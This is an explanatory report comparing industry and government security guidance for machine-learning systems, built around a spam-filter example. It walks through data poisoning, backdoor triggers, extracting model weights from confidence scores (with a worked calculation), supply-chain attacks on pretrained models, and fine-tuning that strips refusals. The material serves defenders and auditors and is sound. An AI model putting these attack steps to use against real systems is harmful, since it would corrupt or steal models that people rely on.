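# Company security guidance for machine-learning systems compared with government guidance

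## The machine-learning pipeline, the attacks on it, and the documents that address them

Machine-learning security means protecting systems that learn from data against people who want to corrupt, deceive or copy them. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other large technology firms have published security advice for these systems since 2019. Governments have added taxonomies, principles, joint guidelines and, more recently, some binding rules. Most of these documents start from the machine-learning pipeline, which consists of collecting data, training, testing and storing a model, and running it for users. An attacker's options depend largely on which of these steps they can reach.

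### A spam filter, step by step

A company that runs an email service might train its own spam filter. Users press a button to report a message as spam, or to mark one in the spam folder as "not spam". The company collects these reports as labelled examples, adds a public dataset of old emails, and trains a model on both, perhaps starting from a language model that another firm has already trained. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The company then tests the model on messages it kept out of training, stores the file of weights and uses the filter on incoming mail. Because spam changes, the company repeats this process every week.

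Data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, happens at the first step of the pipeline. Spammers can do it without a stolen password, using a batch of accounts and the report button. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview drawn from anti-abuse work at Google, describes advanced spammer groups reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Gmail's filter faced at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

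An experiment from 2008 gives an idea of how little an attacker may need. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that gives every word a score. Leaving aside some smoothing, the score is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. SpamBayes combines the most telling word scores into a score for the whole message. Above 0.9 the message counts as spam, at 0.15 or below it counts as legitimate, and anything in between is "unsure".

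The attack consisted of emails filled with ordinary words, which the victim correctly labeled as spam. If a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages, its spam score is about 0.05. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises the score to about 0.83. When that many attack emails were added to a training set of 10,000, roughly 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because each email contained a whole dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail combined.

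This is indiscriminate poisoning, which degrades a model's performance in general, whereas targeted poisoning degrades it only for chosen inputs. Nelson's team imagined a contractor who tries to make a client miss a competitor's bid by sending the client spam full of the competitor's company, product and staff names. They added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

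A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Our spammer could put an odd phrase into a few thousand messages and mark them all "not spam". The filter would learn to associate the phrase with good mail, and the spammer could then add it to any message. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, traces the method to a 2017 attack called BadNets, in which the trigger was a small patch in the corner of a picture. According to the taxonomy, indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up as a fall in accuracy during routine monitoring, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A backdoored filter can score normally on the company's weekly test because none of the test messages contains the phrase.

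Anything in the pipeline that the company took from elsewhere is open to a supply-chain attack. Somebody may have poisoned the public dataset before the company downloaded it. The pre-trained language model may carry a backdoor, and researchers have built backdoors that survive further training by the next user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that a model file saved in Pickle, a common format, can run arbitrary code on the machine that opens it. Scanning tools catch some malicious files but may miss the most sophisticated ones. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which agencies from eight countries issued together in March 2026, cites 2025 research that found malicious model files still reaching popular sharing platforms without any security check flagging them.

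Once the filter exists, it can be a target of model theft, which takes two forms. Weight theft is copying the file of weights, by breaking in or with the help of an insider. The research institute RAND grades defences against it on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Model extraction is recreating all or part of a model from its answers to queries. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs.

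Researchers have carried out an extraction attack on a real spam filter. The security company Proofpoint sold a product that wrote spam scores into the headers of the emails it processed. If a customer's mail server bounced messages sent to non-existent addresses, the bounce could carry the score back to the sender. Researchers collected enough scores to train a copycat model, studied which features led to favourable scores, and used them to write emails the original would also score favourably. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much this mattered, saying that the product did not use this intermediate score directly for blocking, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a second detection engine. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". Vassilev and colleagues class the episode as a demonstration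 by researchers, with no known attack in the wild. Still, the flaw affected all versions of the product, and the remedy was to change the configuration to reject mail to invalid addresses early or leave the scores out of the headers.

Attackers can also target a running model in three other ways. In evasion, they alter the input but not the model, as when a spammer rewrites a message until it gets through a spam filter. In model inversion, they use the model to infer features of its training data. In membership inference, they determine whether a particular record, such as one person's email, was in the training set.

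### Why ordinary software security is not enough

The filter is still software on a server, and a company that neglects passwords, updates and access rights can lose the model's weights the same way it can lose payroll data. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The eight agencies likewise present their advice as an addition to general supply-chain management.

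Those measures are meant to find faulty code or intruders, and a poisoned filter involves neither. A reviewer could read every line of the training program and find it correct, because the program fitted the model to the examples as intended. The damage is in the weights, though no single weight is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data, such as a phrase that really does mark good mail, unless the defender assumes something about the attack. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that defenders can establish that ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, and that this seems less true of machine learning. Because there is no line of code to patch, the company has to find the bad examples and train again, or try to prune the behaviour out of the model.

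Access control fails to stop extraction for a different reason. It determines who may query the model, but the extractor may be a paying customer whose individual queries all look normal. Bursztein advised returning as little information as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often anyone can probe. But rate limits, by Bursztein's account, were a major cause of the black market in accounts and IP addresses, which attackers buy to get around the limits.

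Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. As a result, advice on the subject goes out of date unusually quickly.

### Threat models, trust boundaries and controls

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and what stops them. For the spam filter, it would list the users' mail, the weights and the filter's accuracy as things to protect, and the spammer with a thousand accounts, the scheming contractor and the disgruntled employee as possible attackers. The UK NCSC's *Machine learning principles* adds the useful questions of what would happen to the rest of the system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice,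 given that the model cannot be relied on to report it.

A trust boundary is the line in a system where someone must check data or commands before relying on them. Every mail server has one where outside messages arrive. The spam filter has a second between the report button and the training set, which is easy to overlook because the reports come from the company's own logged-in users. A third surrounds the downloaded language model. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models in general as untrusted components, so that a bad output can do only limited harm.

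A control is a specific safeguard, technical or organisational, that reduces a named risk. Bursztein proposed several for exactly this kind of filter:

- Limit how many training examples any one user or address can contribute.
- Run each new filter beside the previous one on the same traffic and look at how much has changed.
- Keep a fixed "golden" set of attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before launch.

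Nelson and colleagues tested another defense, which measures each message's effect on training and discards messages that do marked harm. It made the dictionary attack considerably less effective. None of these defenses is complete. A spammer with enough bought accounts can stay under any per-user limit, and a golden set catches a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger.

### Who writes the documents

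Advice on all this comes in five forms, which differ in authorship and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | A firm that builds or sells machine-learning systems | Nothing, unless a contract with the firm repeats the advice |
| Shared industry framework | Several companies together, or a non-profit body with outside contributors | No legal penalty, though customers may ask about it |
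| Government guidance | A cybersecurity or standards agency, often jointly with others abroad | No direct penalty |
| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body such as ISO | Possible loss of a certificate, or of a contract that demands one |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one | Fines, orders or exclusion from a market |

Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling*, a short list of attacks to consider, is company guidance. Bursztein's overview is close to company guidance, though it appeared on a personal site. Two shared frameworks recur in the literature. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by a US non-profit organisation, catalogues attackers' goals and methods with real cases. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from an international group best known for its list of website flaws, is a similar catalogue for software built on large language models.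 Voluntary guidance can become a requirement if a regulator cites a standard or a large buyer copies a government's recommendations into its purchasing terms.

Company and government documents often draw on one another, which complicates comparing them. The UK NCSC refers developers to a Microsoft article that describes the attacks. The NIST taxonomy has a co-author from Cisco, the network equipment maker. The eight agencies label their risks with NIST's reference numbers and refer readers to OWASP for advice on language models. When a company document seems to fill a gap in a government one, the government document may already refer readers to it.

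### Three kinds of gap

A catalogue may omit a threat entirely. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) described eleven types of attack and looked for each in the existing catalogues. They found no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy for two of them, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, and none in MITRE ATLAS for several others. Some of these gaps may only be differences in terminology. NIST's glossary has an entry for "fine-tuning circumvention", meaning further training that removes a model's refusals, which looks much the same as adversarial fine-tuning.

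Advice may also be too general to act on. One fair test is whether an engineer could tell, a month later, if the team had followed it. The eight agencies recommend sanitisation to counter poisoned data, and say it can include filtering, sampling and normalisation, but an engineer in charge of the spam filter would still not know what to filter. Bursztein recommends limiting contributions per user, so the engineer would know what to count, but doesn't give a number. The vagueness is partly deliberate. The UK NCSC writes for every type of data and model and says its principles are not a checklist, while the eight agencies tell security staff to consult detailed technical guidance for implementation. Company guidance has its best chance to improve on government guidance here, because a company can describe one system it has defended.

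Finally, a duty may exist that nobody can enforce. NIST states in a footnote that its taxonomy does not have "the force or effect of law", and adding technical detail would not change that. Competitors are not obliged to follow a company's published advice either. A company can, however, bind its own suppliers and customers by contract, and the eight agencies recommend writing security requirements into these contracts. If the spam filter's maker buys a poisoned dataset, such a clause may give it a claim against the seller, but the users whose mail went missing are not parties to that contract.

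## 2019 to 2020: Microsoft's threat model for machine learning

In November 2019 Microsoft published three linked documents on attacks against machine learning. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) catalogued the attacks. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added countermeasures for each attack and questions for engineers to ask about their own systems. The third document, a bug bar written by the same team as the second, helps the staff who receive reports of flaws decide what to fix first.

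All three extend the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's standard procedure for writing secure software. It goes back to CodeRed, a worm that exploited a one-line error in the company's web server in July 2001. In early 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, and the SDL grew out of that work. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Microsoft staff, credits the SDL with a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista.

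### Attacks that break no access rule

*Failure Modes* was a joint project with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and its intended readers included lawyers and policymakers. The literature had grown by more than 200 papers in two years. Siva Kumar and colleagues condensed it into eleven attacks and six accidental failures, such as a system that passes its tests and then fails when its surroundings change slightly. Most entries come with a published example. In one, researchers poisoned 8% of a medical dataset and changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by about 75% for half of the patients. Another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations, which let users corrupt it.

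The catalogue records whether the attacker breaks a technical rule about access. In seven of the eleven attacks, including poisoning and model stealing, the attacker does not. Siva Kumar and colleagues stressed this because developers and lawyers had kept picturing these attacks as ordinary break-ins. In the longer version of the catalogue, they also asked, without answering, whether prosecutors could use the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against someone who tampers with a shared model, whether the site that hosts the model has a duty to check it, and whether a developer who unknowingly builds it into a product is liable for the damage.

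Adam Shostack, who writes and teaches about threat modelling, thought the column needed a diagram of the system with the attacker's position marked. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he took the catalogue's first example, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a healthy scan as abnormal. The catalogue lists this attack as needing no special privileges. But the attacker needs write permission to put the altered X-ray back in the hospital's image store, which a diagram would have made obvious.

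Shostack's objection is a good one for the X-ray, but weaker for model stealing, where the attacker can be a paying customer, and for a spammer who can use a report button. A general table probably can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on who can reach which part of a particular system.

### Questions for a design review

Marshall and colleagues wrote for security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap. They wanted the two groups to be able to talk without learning each other's jobs. Their most important instruction is to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and the organisation that supplies it. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and because so many teams trained on unvetted public datasets.

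Microsoft's example is a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website's database and changes the figures. The company is still connected to the right site, so checking the source's identity doesn't reveal the attack, and the model learns from false prices. A team that had assumed the provider was compromised would have put a trust boundary between the website and the training set, and would have compared each day's figures with those it normally receives.

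The questions that follow from this are concrete. Among them are:

- How would you know if someone had tampered with your data?
- Do you train on inputs from users, and how do you check them?
- Could you trace a bad record back to the point where it entered the dataset?
- Can you quarantine bad records and retrain, or go back to an earlier model?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores that somebody could record and copy?
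- How would you attack your own data sources if you wanted to harm a competitor?

For the maker of a spam filter, the question about users concerns the "not spam" button. Going back to an earlier model, the subject of another question, requires old training sets and weights, which a company that retrains every week might well have been deleting. Other questions cover suppliers and harm to customers, such as whether the company could quickly cut off a partner who misuses its model. There is no pass mark, so a team can answer "we wouldn't know" to the first question and still launch.

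Shostack welcomed the documents but had three complaints about this part, including that he couldn't see any change in how engineers should view trust boundaries, despite the heading. Tracking where data comes from is already part of drawing the boundaries. He is right in theory, but some security analysts at the time assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been security-tested, so some people needed the reminder.

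He also noticed that three of the eight questions about customer harm concern trolling or bad publicity, which he put down to Tay, while there is very little on bias. He objected that "How would you know?" is a question for a review just before launch, and that teams should be asked "How will you know?" at the start. If nobody recorded where the training examples came from as they arrived, a team that first hears the question a week before release can't answer it.

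### Eleven threats and their ratings

The second half of the document describes each of the eleven attacks and gives mitigations, a parallel from traditional security and a severity rating, which Microsoft uses to decide how urgently to fix a flaw. The parallels are meant to help security engineers understand unfamiliar attacks. For example, a backdoored model from an outside supplier corresponds to a compromised software update. The table combines the parallels and ratings with the access column from *Failure Modes*.

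| Threat | Breaks access rules? | Traditional parallel | Severity in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs (perturbation) | No | Remote elevation of privilege, or temporary denial of service | Critical or Important, depending on the variant |
| Data poisoning, targeted | No | Trojan on a machine, with the attacker persisting on the network | Critical |
| Data poisoning, indiscriminate | No | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
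| Model inversion | No | Covert information disclosure | Important, or Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference | No | Data privacy | None; left to privacy staff |
| Model stealing | No | Read-only tampering, information disclosure | Important in security-sensitive models, Moderate otherwise |
| Reprogramming a model for another task | No | Abuse of a service | Important to Critical |
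| Deceptive objects in the physical world | No | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Provider recovers the customer's training data | Yes | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, Moderate otherwise |
| Attack on shared models (supply chain) | Yes | App store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| Backdoored model from a provider | Yes | Compromised update mechanism | Critical |
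| Flaws in underlying software | Yes | Compromised open-source component | Up to Critical |

Marshall and colleagues did not explain the ratings, but their parallels suggest the reasoning. They compared targeted poisoning to an intruder who has gained a lasting foothold, and model stealing to reading data without changing it, though they put a question mark after the second parallel. A spam filter would count as security-sensitive, because a spammer with a copy could test messages on it.

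To counter poisoning, Microsoft advises measuring daily how the training data varies, raising an alert when it shifts, and checking inputs. Teams can also train several models on different samples and combine them, choose algorithms that tolerate some bad data, or use Reject on Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues had tried on their spam filter. Advice to take a daily measurement is better than a bare instruction to sanitise the data, because an engineer can check later whether anyone is following it. However, Microsoft doesn't say how large a shift should raise an alert. Later experiments would have to show whether such defences work.

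The introduction presents the mitigations as steps in use at Microsoft, but some entries contradict this. The document suggests differential privacy against membership inference, which adds randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result, but calls it a nascent field at Microsoft. To protect data from a provider that wants its customer's data, it suggests homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but says the company was investing little in it. The entry on backdoored models says that the damage is done once the backdoor is discovered, and recommends training all sensitive models in-house, which is sound advice but expensive for anyone who rents machine learning as a service.

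### Recovering a model by solving equations

The model-stealing entry advises returning rounded confidence values, because most honest callers don't need many decimal places. This is the only advice in the entry specific enough to test by hand. It is meant to hinder an attack from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which the entry cites.

Their simplest target is logistic regression, a common type of model for yes-or-no decisions. It takes d numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

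p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can calculate the left-hand side, known as the log-odds, and already knows x, having chosen it. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias). With d + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others, the attacker can solve for every weight and the bias.

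Take a model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Rounded probability | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The log-odds at (0, 0) equal the bias, because the weights are multiplied by zero. Subtracting the bias from the other two log-odds gives the weights. The unrounded answers give the attacker weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, which are the model's exact parameters. The answers rounded to two decimals give 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49.

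For most purposes the rounded copy is just as good. All three numbers have shrunk by nearly the same proportion, so the line where the copy switches from "no" to "yes" has hardly moved. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the copy and the original disagree on fewer than 2 in 10,000 of them. The attacker can also recover some precision with one more query, at (−1, 0). It returns 0.18 after rounding, and combining that with the answer at (1, 0) improves the estimate of the first weight from 1.95 to 1.98.

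Rounding does make attacks harder when the model's confidence is high. Near a probability of 0.5, rounding to two decimals shifts the log-odds by at most 0.02. Near 0.99 it can shift them by 0.7, and a probability of 0.998 becomes 1.00, which has no finite log-odds. Attackers have to avoid high-confidence inputs, or send more queries and average out the errors.

Tramèr and colleagues had measured the effect of rounding three years before Microsoft gave the advice. For logistic regression with more than two classes, rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack, and BigML, one of the services they attacked, already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals did weaken the attack, but it still did far better than one using only the final label.

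Rounding affects decision trees differently. These models sort an input through a series of yes-or-no branches, and the attack uses the exact confidence value to identify the branch. Rounding can give different branches the same value, making them harder to tell apart. Rounding to three or four decimals made the attack much less effective on most of the trees that classify, but had no effect on trees that predict a number. The value of the advice therefore depends on the type of model, but the Microsoft entry doesn't mention this.

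On the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and it would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Withholding confidence values raised the average to about 2,050 queries, roughly 50 times as many, which would have cost about 20 cents at Amazon's price per prediction at the time.

The entry's other suggestion, to answer only complete queries, helps a little. Tramèr and colleagues copied a BigML decision tree that rates credit risk with 1,150 queries when they could leave fields blank, and with 1,722 when they filled in every field. The number of queries grows with the size of the model. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, so nobody would copy a model with billions of parameters this way.

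### How the ratings changed in 2023

In August 2023 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, announced new severity ratings in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The 2019 bug bar now describes nine threats but refers readers to the new classification for severity levels.

Microsoft's 2019 ratings depended mostly on the type of attack, while the newer ones depend more on who is harmed and how confidential the target is. As of November 2024, Microsoft's table no longer distinguished targeted from untargeted poisoning. Microsoft rated poisoning Critical if the model made decisions that affected other users or showed them content directly, and Low if only the attacker was affected.

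Model stealing is Critical when the company classes the model's design or weights as confidential, Important when it classes them as general, and Low when they are public. Model stealing was rated Important at most in 2019, but it can now be rated as severe as poisoning. Membership inference, which previously had no rating, is now Moderate for confidential data. Altered inputs are now rated lower in many cases. They are Critical only if they let an attacker steal another user's data or act in that user's name without the user clicking on anything. If they only change the output, Microsoft passes the report to a separate process for content problems.

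Reporters must also show that a backdoor survives into the finished model and that a trigger can activate it. An inference attack counts only if it is sufficiently accurate, but Microsoft gives no figure for this.

The new categories do not cover direct theft of weights. If someone copies the weights file from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft classes this as Information Disclosure, an existing category for leaks of any kind. It classes changing the stored weights as Tampering. There is a case for treating the theft as an ordinary leak, because the remedy for a leaking storage account is the same whatever the account contains.

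Microsoft's 2019 list of eleven threats defines model stealing as copying a model through legitimate queries, so a team outside Microsoft that works through the list finds no entry on protecting the model file itself. The general rules of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) cover theft of the file, but the machine-learning guidance does not.

### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

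Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations that might have needed these documents, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in smaller firms were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about phishing emails and malware.

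The best-known result is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. According to the body of the paper, however, three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer, and 22 of the remaining 25 lacked the tools. The headline figure seems to include those three among the organisations without tools. The true share is between 79% and 89%, depending on whether the three had them, so the conclusion holds, but Microsoft repeated "twenty-five out of the 28 businesses" in October 2020 without the qualification.

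Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Nobody chose the supply chain, which Microsoft had rated Critical. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one vote.)

There are good reasons to be cautious about these interviews. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, nearly all were American or European, and none were start-ups. The interviewers worked for a company that sells machine-learning services and used Microsoft's own list of attacks. However, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants, which also found low awareness of security and privacy threats among people who build machine-learning systems.

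Many of the security analysts in Microsoft's survey expected popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against these attacks. Ten organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness. A list of questions for customers will not help them much if they leave robustness to the provider.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

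Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues also asked for a public repository of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that security analysts already used for ordinary intrusions. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released one, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations. Like ATT&CK, it is a grid with the attacker's goals (tactics) along the top and the methods for reaching each goal (techniques) underneath.

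The 2019 documents treat each attack separately, whereas the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix lets an analyst follow an attack from one stage to the next. Microsoft reported that in its experience attackers steal a model to work out how to evade the original, rather than for its own sake, and that they combine these methods with phishing and other familiar techniques. The matrix started with a handful of case studies, including Tay and the copying of Proofpoint's spam filter.

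In one case study, a security researcher got into the systems of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, through a misconfiguration that let him create a valid account. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page* notes that he used no adversarial machine learning, but that someone with that access to the training data could have made the model misclassify whatever they liked.

The matrix grew into MITRE ATLAS, whose *October 2021* (2021) release notes list 30 techniques and 15 case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations as of September 2025. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques, and EC-Council, a training company, counts 57 case studies.

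The growth comes partly from new attacks on AI agents and partly from more contributors, so the totals are a poor measure of how often anyone uses these techniques. Since September 2025, MITRE has partly addressed this problem by giving each technique a maturity level. "Feasible", for instance, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Companies can use these levels to prioritize threats that attackers have really used over those that exist only in papers, which the 2019 ratings did not allow.

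### NIST's draft of 2019

Governments had little comparable guidance. The European Union had a checklist for trustworthy AI, but it covered much more than security. The closest counterpart was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which NIST published on 30 October 2019. It sorted the academic literature into attacks, defences and consequences and added a glossary. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, which partnered with Microsoft on the Threat Matrix a year later.

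Microsoft's threat model and the NIST draft both cover poisoning, altered inputs, extraction, inversion and membership inference, and both list Reject on Negative Impact as a defence against poisoning. The NIST draft is more specific about how poisoning works, with separate entries for inserting new examples, changing the labels of existing ones, changing the inputs, and tampering with the learning algorithm.

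Tabassi and colleagues also warned that defences often slow a system down or make it less accurate, that differential privacy lowers accuracy, and that homomorphic encryption limits which calculations are possible. Marshall and colleagues recommended research into both methods but didn't mention these drawbacks.

The draft gives engineers little they could use in their daily work. It has no review questions or severity ratings, and Tabassi and colleagues did not try to estimate how likely or how damaging an attack would be. Its hierarchy of attacks omits malicious providers and poisoned models on sharing sites, both of which Microsoft covered. It also includes no defence aimed specifically at extraction, whereas Microsoft at least suggested rounding.

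In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a co-author from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute told NIST that the draft mainly summarised academic work on supervised classification, where a model learns from labelled examples how to sort data into categories. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would shape policy. Tabassi and colleagues had themselves noted that most research dealt with supervised systems, typically for classifying images.

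NIST never finished the document. It closed the comment period in January 2020, and the publication history shows nothing more until March 2023, when a new draft replaced it. NIST published the final version of the new draft in January 2024. In the meantime, Microsoft offered better practical advice on design reviews.

Inside Microsoft, the 2019 documents were more than voluntary guidance because the company could require its engineers to follow them. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that year that Microsoft had changed its development process across the whole organisation, and that all its engineers building machine-learning systems now had a threat model to work through before launch. They gave no figures on how many teams did so or what those teams found.

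## 2021 to 2024: Google's Secure AI Framework and the cloud companies' control lists

Microsoft's 2019 documents are organized by attack and suggest how to counter each one. The risk assessment framework the company published in December 2021 lists what a team should have in place at each step of building a model. In the announcement, Microsoft wrote that relying too much on academic research into adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice", because a secure model also needs a secure supply chain and sound management. Google and Amazon later published control lists that also cover which company has to apply each safeguard, an important question for anyone who rents a model.

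### Microsoft's controls for each stage

Microsoft did not want to give security staff another new process, so it took controls from ISO 27001, an international information-security standard that many companies already follow, and applied them across the machine-learning pipeline. Its framework covers eight areas: written policies, data collection, data processing, training, deployment, monitoring, incident management and recovery.

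Each entry has a control, a threat statement describing what could happen without it, and guidance on carrying it out. For access to data, Microsoft tells teams to check a dataset's cryptographic hash before using the data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if even a single record changes. The threat statement is "Datasets are altered without authorization", and the guidance includes restricting access by role and auditing the accounts that have it.

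An engineer could check a month later whether the team had followed some of this guidance. If a team finds that it trained a model on untracked data, it should pull the model from production until it has matched the model to a known dataset. It should also keep a full copy of every model's training data. Before training on data that comes in while a model is running, the team should examine it as carefully as any other new data. This applies to a spam filter that learns from its users' mail.

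Other entries look unfinished. One item under model selection reads, in full, "Ensure that processes exist." Another, under security testing, begins "Formal acceptance testing criteria haven't been defined and documented", which reads like an auditor's finding rather than advice. The suggested severity levels overlap, so a model trained on sensitive personal data counts as both critical and high. Datasets have separate entries for storage, access and integrity, but the file of weights has none, as in the 2019 list.

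The framework also includes a starter table that rates five kinds of attack. Microsoft gave poisoning a low likelihood and a high impact, and extraction a high likelihood and a low impact. The low likelihood is surprising because the company had called poisoning the greatest threat in machine learning two years earlier. According to Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*, Microsoft's Siva Kumar also said that most organisations were worried about it. The rating and the concern are compatible if poisoning is rare but very damaging. Microsoft gave no evidence for its ratings and told readers to draw up their own. A webmail provider would probably rate the likelihood of poisoning higher, because spammers made at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter within a few months.

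### Google's six elements

Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023. In the launch post, Google set out six elements:

1. Extend existing security protections to AI systems.
2. Include AI in threat detection and incident response, for instance by monitoring the inputs and outputs of generative models.
3. Automate defences, because attackers will probably use AI too.
4. Apply consistent controls across all of the organisation's platforms.
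5. Keep testing and adjusting the controls, for example with red teams, who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
6. Assess each AI system's risks as part of the business process that uses it.

Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that ordinary safeguards can deal with many AI risks, and that organisations should get these right even while they look for more advanced methods (*Google lays out its vision for securing AI*, 2023). Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* likewise describes much of the framework as familiar from ordinary software development.

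The first version of Google's guidance was too general to act on. *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to putting the framework's six elements into practice, tells organisations to "stay on top of" data poisoning and other new attacks. It gives training on clean data as an example of what developers should do, but doesn't explain how to tell whether data is clean. Much of the rest is about assembling a team, teaching it the basics of AI and reviewing existing controls.

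Like Microsoft's threat model, Google's framework is voluntary only for those outside the company. Google's *Why SAIF?* describes it as a public version of the company's internal framework, and Hansen (2025) told Congress on Google's behalf that it "governs how we embed controls" in AI systems.

### Two risks on Google's map

Google later published the much more detailed *SAIF Risk Map*. It divides an AI system into four components (data, infrastructure, model and application) and covers 15 risks. For each risk, the map shows where it enters the system, where somebody might notice it, and where an organisation can reduce it.

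Separate pages match the risks to controls, which now number 24, and assign the controls to two groups. Model creators train or develop models for themselves or others, and model consumers use models to build products. A company that trains a spam filter and runs it for its own users belongs to both groups. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as creation.

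The table shows where two of the risks appear on the map and which controls Google's *Risks* page lists for them. Model exfiltration is Google's term for weight theft, though it also covers theft of model code.

| | Data poisoning | Model exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | Before the company collects the data, in storage, or during processing and training | Poorly secured systems for storing or serving the model |
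| Where it shows | While filtering data, training, tuning and testing; later, in the model's outputs | In attacks on the storage or serving systems |
| Controls | Training data sanitisation, integrity management, access controls, inventory, secure-by-default tools | Access controls, inventory, secure-by-default tools |
| Who can reduce it | Creators | Creators and consumers |

Four of the five controls against poisoning help if someone breaks into the spam filter's training set and edits it. An inventory records which datasets and models exist, access controls limit who can reach them, integrity management makes tampering detectable, and secure tools give an intruder fewer ways in. These four do not help against a spammer who reports spam as "not spam" from a thousand accounts, because those reports arrive through the proper channel and nobody alters them afterwards.

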